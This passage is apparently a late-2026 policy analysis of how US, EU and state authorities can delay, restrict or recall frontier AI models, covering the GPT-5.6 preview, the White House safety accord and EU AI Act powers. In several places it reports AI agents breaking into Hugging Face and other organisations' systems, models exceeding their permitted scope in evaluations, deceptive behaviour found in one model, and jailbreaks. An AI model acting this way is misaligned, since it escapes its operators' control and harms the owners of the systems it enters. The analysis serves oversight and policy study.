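| Mention of consequences | The Anthropic order was so recent that nobody needed to mention it | No public account contains an explicit threat |

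A court that heard testimony about Lutnick's call might well find coercion, but *Vullo* also requires that officials meant to punish or suppress speech. The reported reason for the GPT-5.6 request was the model's hacking ability. Nobody has suggested that officials disliked the opinions in its output or wanted to silence OpenAI. *Vullo* fits the Pentagon dispute better, because a California court found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

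### Whether delaying a model restricts speech

OpenAI could instead argue that releasing a model is a form of speech and that officials restrained it in advance. Courts have not settled this question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export rules on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also recognised that code performs functions, which the government may have good reason to regulate. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

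A model can write essays and answer political questions, and people have a constitutional interest in receiving information as well as providing it. The same model can also break into computers, and a restriction based on that ability would probably face intermediate scrutiny, the test courts apply to rules aimed at something other than a message. The government would have to show that the restriction serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

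Preventing cyber-attacks is important, so a case would depend on how narrow the restriction was. Officials asked OpenAI to hold back entire models, including their ability to draft a letter or explain a tax form. They could have asked it to withhold only the advanced cyber features, as OpenAI later did with GPT-6 Astra. But including the cheaper versions wasn't arbitrary, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models as "High" risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical".

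If a court treated a release like the showing of a film, the informal process would be hard to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected, and that any restraint before the ruling must be brief. The GPT-5.6 preview was brief, but no official had to go to court or prove anything.

Few people could have brought such a case. OpenAI had agreed to the delay and wanted to launch. Customers outside the preview would have faced the same obstacle as the social-media users in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), who could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgement, was likely to cause them future harm. GPT-5.6 customers would have had better evidence of cause, because OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request. But the preview would probably have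 ended before a judge could lift the restriction.

The First Amendment is thus of little use in challenging a short delay imposed over a model's hacking ability. It would be much more useful if officials made a release depend on a model's answers about politics, a danger the Center for American Progress also raises.

### Whether the delay reduced any risk

To find out, outsiders would need to know which weaknesses CAISI and other testers found between 26 June and 9 July, and whether OpenAI fixed them before releasing the model to the public. Running the same attacks against the preview and released versions would measure any change directly. Altman's mention of "many changes" is too vague to help. Some changes may have loosened the safeguards, since OpenAI said it would use feedback from the preview to reduce unnecessary blocks.

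OpenAI says that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models. That suggests a real improvement, but OpenAI was already describing the safeguards as its strongest yet when the preview began, so the figure can't show what the extra 13 days added.

Outsiders would also need to know what attackers could do without GPT-5.6. Irregular, a security company, tested Sol against commonly used systems. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5, which was already available, had found the most severe of the vulnerabilities Sol found, at a similar or slightly lower cost per success. OpenAI's tests showed a bigger advance, with Sol matching Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. Fable 5 was also back on public sale from 1 July, so for the last eight days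 of the delay, an attacker who could get past its safeguards had a comparable model. If Irregular's results are typical, the 13-day delay kept little new capability from the public.

The delay could still have been worthwhile if the preview partners used their head start to find and patch flaws in important software. It would help to know how many flaws they patched and how much work defenders outside the preview could not do. Public accounts of the release give neither figure.

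Limiting which customers can use a model also doesn't stop the model from exceeding its instructions. According to the system card, GPT-5.6 did this more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks, though still rarely. In a UK AISI cyber evaluation that began on 25 July, models went beyond the permitted scope 19 times, and OpenAI says that two of those cases involved Sol.

Forkast, a news site, claims that UK AISI's findings pointed to jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 potentially more severe than those that had led the government to act against Fable 5. The claim is secondhand and the comparison is hard to make, so it needs checking against the institute's own results. If it is correct, officials cleared a model with a worse flaw than the one that had led them to shut down Fable 5. CAISI could help settle this by publishing what it found in GPT-5.6 and when OpenAI fixed it, without details that attackers could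 still use.

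## The White House Accord of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. By late September Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the development of new models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Trump blamed such concerns on "negative forces", Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. But on 29 September he and six technology executives signed a page of voluntary safety promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.)

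### Four layers of controls

The executives were Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

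ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
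2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone else and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that nobody outside the company has used. That is an advantage over the June executive order, whose review period depends on a planned release.

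The companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. In 2023 the White House obtained promises of testing by outside experts, and the accord goes further by asking an outsider to check each company's own controls.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking its promises and assigns no agency to enforce them. The signatories accept only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but neither description makes it enforceable in court.

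The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies that deceive consumers, could enforce the accord indirectly by punishing a developer for breaking a public promise. That would give companies some reason to take the accord seriously. But the commission would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust" when nobody has defined the word, and it would probably bring its case after the release.

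### The milestones announced in December

On 3 December administration officials met the signatories, and the White House announced dates for carrying out the promises. CNA published a summary of the White House statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the passage on technical controls more fully. The White House used firmer language for some milestones than for others.

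| Due | What the companies are to do | White House wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models' alignment | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim" |

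The board meeting is only a stated aim, although the findings are supposed to go to the committee. The other three provisions are firm but voluntary commitments.

The second commitment requires the companies to announce a schedule for the technical controls by the end of December, but the White House gave no date by which those controls must work. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still be building the systems meant to catch a model breaking into someone else's network.

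The order of the dates is also a little odd, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. Auditors could use that month to criticise a draft, but they can't check a company against the standards until those exist.

### Who audits, and who sees the result

Each company chooses its own auditor. Cato considers this a strength because auditors won't need a government licence, which it thinks would bring the usual problems of state licensing. The text doesn't specify who pays the auditors, but the December statement has the companies "hire" them, so they presumably pay them. An auditor that wants to keep its client then has a reason to be lenient, a problem that financial auditing has never fully solved.

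An audit can be useful even when the company chooses the auditor. METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities when OpenAI let them examine its systems. But OpenAI wanted to find those flaws. A company that wanted a clean report could choose a less demanding auditor or give the auditor a narrower task. The accord doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so outsiders may not be able to compare one company's audit with another's.

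Government officials may not see the audits, because the auditor reports to the board committee and the companies have not promised to show the findings to the government or publish them. Customers cannot draw much confidence from a report they can't read, although the signatories say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Officials who want to know about a dangerous model will still depend on what the developer tells them or on tests by CAISI.

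No finding requires a company to delay a release. The committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems, but there is no deadline for fixing them and no promise to hold the model back in the meantime. Directors could insist on a delay, as they could before the accord.

The auditor must also judge whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", which is different from judging whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's internal tests caught deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra, so an auditor might well have concluded that this part of the controls was working. OpenAI chose to shelve the model, but it would still have been free to release it.

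### Whether companies can police themselves

Trump argues that new rules would slow American companies in their race with China, and that the government can already deal with wrongdoing. He promised to look for "BAD" using the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

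A better argument than Trump's is that the companies know their models best and can act on a warning within hours, as OpenAI did when it stopped a training run on 20 September. They agreed to hire auditors within about three months, while Congress had still not agreed on the main elements of an AI law by December. They can also revise their standards as models change. Cato adds that audits could find a faulty process before it does harm, and that after an accident they would help a court tell recklessness from an honest oversight. On the day of the signing, Altman said that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model, and he had just shelved one.

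Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents, and warned that the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. Even Amodei, who signed, told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

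Pascal's point about the race is the hardest to answer. The signatories promised one another that they would have controls, but said nothing about how fast they would release models. A company whose auditor finds a serious problem still has to decide whether to delay the release and fall behind the other five. Companies that didn't sign have promised nothing, and Cato asks what would happen if a new developer ignored the accord.

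The six companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which might eventually lead to a common rule on when to hold a model back. Such a rule would carry legal risk, because competitors that agree to delay products may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies may therefore need a statute that protects them if they agree to hold models back, which is the restraint that would matter most.

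The accord may well improve safety inside the companies, especially if they choose demanding auditors. But the critics are right that developers still make the release decisions, as they did before 29 September.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy and the government's dealings with AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

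At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to report on AI risks. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three subjects for that report: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days to submit its own report to Trump. If that period began when the charter was adopted, the report is due around 12 February 2027, about two weeks after the accord's last milestones.

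Under its charter, the force is to consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a duty would give officials information that neither the accord nor the June framework obliges companies to provide, but it wouldn't by itself let them stop a model.

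The force's authority over the accord is less clear. In early October El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the published material that gave it a role in enforcement. Clayton soon described something close to supervision. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the first meeting had set out a "protocol and path" for making sure that companies carry out the accord. By December members of the force were helping to set the dates, but nobody has announced what they can do if a company misses one.

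Clayton has compared this approach to finance, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission developed risk models with the industry. The comparison is awkward for supporters of self-policing, because those agencies have legal power over the banks and brokers they cooperate with. Representative Lori Trahan made a related complaint that the force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

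### Emil Michael's threat

On 19 October, four days after the first meeting, The Information reported that Michael had vowed in an interview with the publication to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

Michael was speaking as the member of the force responsible for the government's relations with AI developers and for how they report incidents. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that, when asked, he called export controls an appropriate way to keep companies in line and mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department as another tool. He gave the example of the June order against Anthropic, saying the company came under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model.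 He also said Trump would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

In Stan's account, Michael was talking about cooperation in general and did not threaten to punish breaches of the accord. He spoke more than two weeks after the signing, so his remarks cannot have pressured anyone to sign. The June order might have, but the companies had other reasons to sign, including the summer's incidents and their earlier promises to take some of the same measures. There is no public sign that officials penalised Microsoft or Amazon for staying out, though it is unclear whether either was asked to sign.

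Developers are therefore probably still free to stay out of the accord, but they are less free to refuse the government. *License To Model*, an article by lawyers published on Mondaq in July, had already put "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the June framework, and said the threat of export controls backed it. Michael confirmed that at least one senior official saw those controls in much the same way.

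Some threat may be useful, as the theory of responsive regulation suggests. Michael's example concerned a model that officials considered dangerous, and if he meant that the government would use export controls only in such cases, a company that hired its auditor in February instead of December would have little to fear from them.

But he doesn't appear to have defined cooperation. An export order is also a poor sanction for breaking most of the companies' promises. The June letter relied on powers over emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, which have no obvious connection to a missed audit. Shutting down a company's best model because its board committee met late would be so out of proportion that few companies would believe the threat. The government needs a smaller penalty for ordinary breaches, such as a fine or a public finding of non-compliance, but the accord provides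 neither.

Cato asks whether a good audit would protect a company from government action, and nobody in the administration has publicly answered. Until someone does, the threat of action could discourage the openness that officials want. A company that receives a bad audit could take it to the government and ask for help, but it would risk an order like Anthropic's. Nothing in the accord prevents the company from keeping the findings within its board committee instead.

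## The European Union's power to restrict or recall models

The EU's AI Act requires developers that sell their most capable models in Europe to look for severe dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents to regulators. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that break these rules and to demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. By early December the Commission had publicly used only its mildest power under the Act, which is to request information.

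### What developers owe before release

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Springlex's annotated copy of the law, *Article 93 Power to request measures*, defines this as a risk from a model's "high-impact capabilities" that could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely through products built on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation among these risks. This range is much wider than that of the hacking benchmark in the US executive order.

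A model falls under these rules if its training uses more than a set amount of computing power, originally 10^25 operations. The European Commission can add other models because of their capabilities, their number of users or the tools they can use. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). Officials should therefore hear about many models before training ends. The developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 52*).

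The developer must also test the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks and protect the model from theft and hacking. A developer that publishes the model's weights still has these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Unlike developers of public chatbots in China, however, it doesn't need an authority's approval before release. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes.

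### From a question to a recall

| Article | What the Commission can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The information is insufficient, or officials are investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request fixes, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; some fixes have further conditions |
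| 101 | Fine the developer | It broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting information, access or measures. Because the Office doesn't have to hold these talks, a developer can use them to settle a problem but not to block a request. *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, requires each information request to state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer.

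The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a model. The European Commission's *Article 92* lists a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts as one trigger for an evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets officials demand the model's weights and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers did. CAISI and UK AISI, by contrast, get only what a developer agrees to give them.

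*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can also request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and legal representation, but the provision leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the provision sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Read literally, it would let officials request a recall without evaluating the model, but they would need an evaluation before requesting a better filter. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect good evidence for a recall too.

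A developer can avoid this by offering to fix the problem during the dialogue. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their conduct. The same procedure would have suited the end of the Fable dispute, when Anthropic made several useful but unenforceable promises to the US government.

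Article 93 uses the word "requests", but the Commission can fine a company for ignoring one, as Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* shows. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 applies the same ceiling to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1 per cent for those refusals. The Commission cannot itself switch off a model, so a company willing to risk the fine could keep one running for a while.

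The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It may do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and it needs only a prima facie finding (one that looks sound at first sight) that the developer has broken the Act. This power is close to an emergency order, but it may not survive a legal challenge. Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures, and a company could argue that the Commission created a new power in rules that should only have covered procedure.

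Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts. Suing doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so a developer that wants to keep selling must also ask a judge to suspend it. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, so it can cancel a fine or change the amount.

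According to Springlex, developers also have the procedural rights set out in an EU law on product checks. Officials must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before they act. In urgent cases they can act first, but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's safety duties are broad, and a separate Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to meet them. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies and other groups, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and commits developers to write a safety report on each one before release and give it to the AI Office.

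Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

Companies can lawfully refuse to sign the code, but the Act still applies to them. Christoph writes that the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" in its guidelines, while other companies can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The EU therefore offers a mild reward for cooperation, which the US arrangements mostly lack.

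Signing doesn't protect a company that has an accident. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and they are likely to face the first formal proceedings.

### What the Commission has done since August

In the year before its powers began, the AI Office relied on talks with developers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some developers in the EU, describes that supervision as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Financial Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission after the summer's hacking incidents, before it could compel them to.

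The Commission's first formal requests followed in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked developers of highly advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the earlier talks. Some developers of advanced models got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

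On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. Unlike much informal government pressure on companies, this warning was backed by a statute, and the courts can review how the Commission uses the power.

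Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites Euronews reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November, the office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, partly because companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

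The Commission had the companies' replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

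Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* quotes the Act's exclusion for models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and the break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission could treat the break-ins as failures to assess risk during internal research. KultureGeek adds that Article 55 covers risks from developing a model. That argument is probably stronger for a model already on sale in Europe than for one that nobody outside the company has used. If the companies win, the Act will share a weakness of the US executive order, which may never apply to internal use.

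### A dangerous capability found after release

Suppose a US developer has been selling a new model in Europe for a week when outside researchers find a simple jailbreak that makes the model write working attacks on water-treatment plants. The developer, which has signed the code, reports the problem to the AI Office and says a fix will take a month.

No one knows how long a restriction would take, because the Commission has never imposed one on a model. The table gives rough estimates.

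| Stage | Ordinary route | Urgent route |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 2–3 weeks | A few days |
| Access and evaluation | 4–8 weeks | Not required |
| Dialogue, hearing and decision | 3–5 weeks | About a week |
| Total | 9–16 weeks | 1–2 weeks |

The first estimate is based on the November questions, which OpenAI and Anthropic apparently answered in 18 days. The law sets no period for an evaluation. Automated hacking tests can finish in a day or two, but officials must first consult the AI Board, arrange access and perhaps appoint experts. The estimate for the last stage includes the normal hearing period of ten working days.

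The developer could end the case much sooner by agreeing to send security-related requests to an older model until the fix is ready. The Commission could make that commitment binding, and customers could keep using the new model for everything else. Most cases would probably end this way, since neither side gains from months of argument over a flaw that both want fixed.

If the developer refuses, the Commission can use the urgent route only if it finds an apparent breach of the Act, and this developer tested its model and reported the problem promptly. Officials could argue that leaving a known danger in place for a month breaches the duty to reduce it, and they might well win, but they would have an easier case against a company that had skipped its tests or hidden the jailbreak. This condition is fairer to honest developers than the US order against Fable was, but it also makes it harder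 for the Commission to act on an equally dangerous jailbreak when the company has behaved well.

Any restriction would apply only to the EU market, so a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European water plant unless the developer changed it worldwide. A recall also couldn't retrieve weights the developer had already published.

### Whether the Commission could act in time

Nine weeks is far too long for a release already under way. The US government got Fable taken offline in about a day, and GPT-5.6's limited preview lasted 13 days.

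According to Arab48, Virkkunen says that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control and that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. The law largely supports her claims. The duty to notify starts before release, the Commission can use its investigative powers without opening formal proceedings, and interim measures can keep a model off the market.

But the Commission can use these powers in time only if it knows about the danger. The notification shows that a model is large but not whether it can attack a water plant, and the safety report may arrive just before launch. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). For now, the Commission would probably depend on a warning from the developer or from testers such as UK AISI.

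The enforcing unit also has few staff. It had 36 in July, The Next Web reports, although Fortune (2026) found that the EU was expanding the AI Office as its powers began. Christoph cites a recommendation to have at least 160 staff supervising these models by 2030. The scientific panel, whose alerts can start an evaluation, did not hold its second regular meeting until 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

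The objection is therefore mostly right about the ordinary route and about how the Commission works today. It applies less to the urgent route, which could stop a planned release if officials had good evidence a couple of weeks beforehand. Until officials use that route, developers have little reason to expect that the Commission could act that quickly.

### Whether companies will keep models out of Europe

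A developer can avoid the Act by not offering its model in the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a version of its Llama model that handles images as well as text. It blamed unpredictable European regulation, although it objected mainly to data-protection rules rather than the Act.

European officials sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). UK AISI had already tested Mythos Preview. Anthropic was also keeping that model from most Americans, so the delay isn't evidence that it feared the EU's AI Act. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

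If a model were kept out of Europe, European defenders would have to manage without a tool that attackers elsewhere might obtain. The Commission would also probably lose its right to test the model, because the Act covers models placed on the EU market. Officials would then have to ask for access as a favour, as they did with Mythos.

Virkkunen answers, in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, that the Act gives innovators "legal certainty" while protecting the public. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that most of the relevant developers have signed the code, which suggests they are not planning to leave. Leaving would also be expensive, because a large developer probably earns more in Europe each year than the maximum fine of 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

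This is a good reply to the fear that companies will abandon Europe, and no major developer has clearly kept a frontier model out because of the Act's enforcement powers. It is less convincing about delays, because a company could launch in the United States and offer the model in Europe a few weeks later, losing only a little revenue. If it used those weeks to complete its safety work, the law would be working as intended, though Europeans would get the model's benefits later.

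The US government may do more than the companies to limit what Europe can test or restrict. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could worsen relations with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, and Stan reports a threat of US tariffs. The US could also block access directly. Under an export order like the one in June, an American developer would need a licence before letting the Commission's foreign testers use its model, even if Article 92 required that access.

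## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

None of the three US states with laws on frontier models gave its officials the European Commission's power to demand that a company recall a dangerous model. Legislators in California and New York passed bills banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, but California's governor vetoed one bill and New York's governor had the ban taken out of the other. Both states now rely on disclosure and fines, and Illinois also requires audits.

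### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), barred a developer from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Such harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure. The ban also applied to a developer's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

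Under the California AI safety bill that Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, developers would have judged the risk themselves and had to defend that judgement later. This was not licensing, because they would not have needed anyone's approval. They would have submitted safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

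Before training began, a developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training and switching off every copy of the model under its control. The developer had to set out in advance when it would do this, and consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The duty did not cover copies on other people's computers, so it offered no way to switch off a model once the developer had published its weights.

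Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only approach might be warranted.

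Newsom's point about size has some merit, since computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. His point about settings is weaker for the dangers the bill addressed, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a homework tutor. He also did not stick to his objection about size. Exactly a year later, he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and no ban on releases.

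### What SB 53 requires

That law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies fit this description. Each must publish a safety framework describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and manages risks from internal use. Each company must follow the standard it writes, but the state doesn't set the level of safety that standard has to meet.

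The frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
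- carries out a cyber-attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than another such model. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may publish this information on the day of release, in an ordinary system card. Every three months or so, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The June executive order has no equivalent duty.

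In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is hurt. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any known injury, so that attack would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Fable jailbreak had hurt nobody when Amazon reported it to federal officials, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report it to California.

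Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. The law has no provision for a court order to stop a release. It leaves other state laws in place, so the attorney general could try to get an order under one of them, but those laws were written for other purposes.

### How New York lost its ban

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. It banned large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As in SB 1047, the ban covered a company's own use of the model as well as its release, with exceptions for training and testing.

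Under the bill, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and a judge could have ordered a company to withdraw a model if the state proved its case. This power to halt might have come too late to prevent a release, because the bill offered an injunction "for a violation" and a developer could have argued that it committed no violation until it deployed the model.

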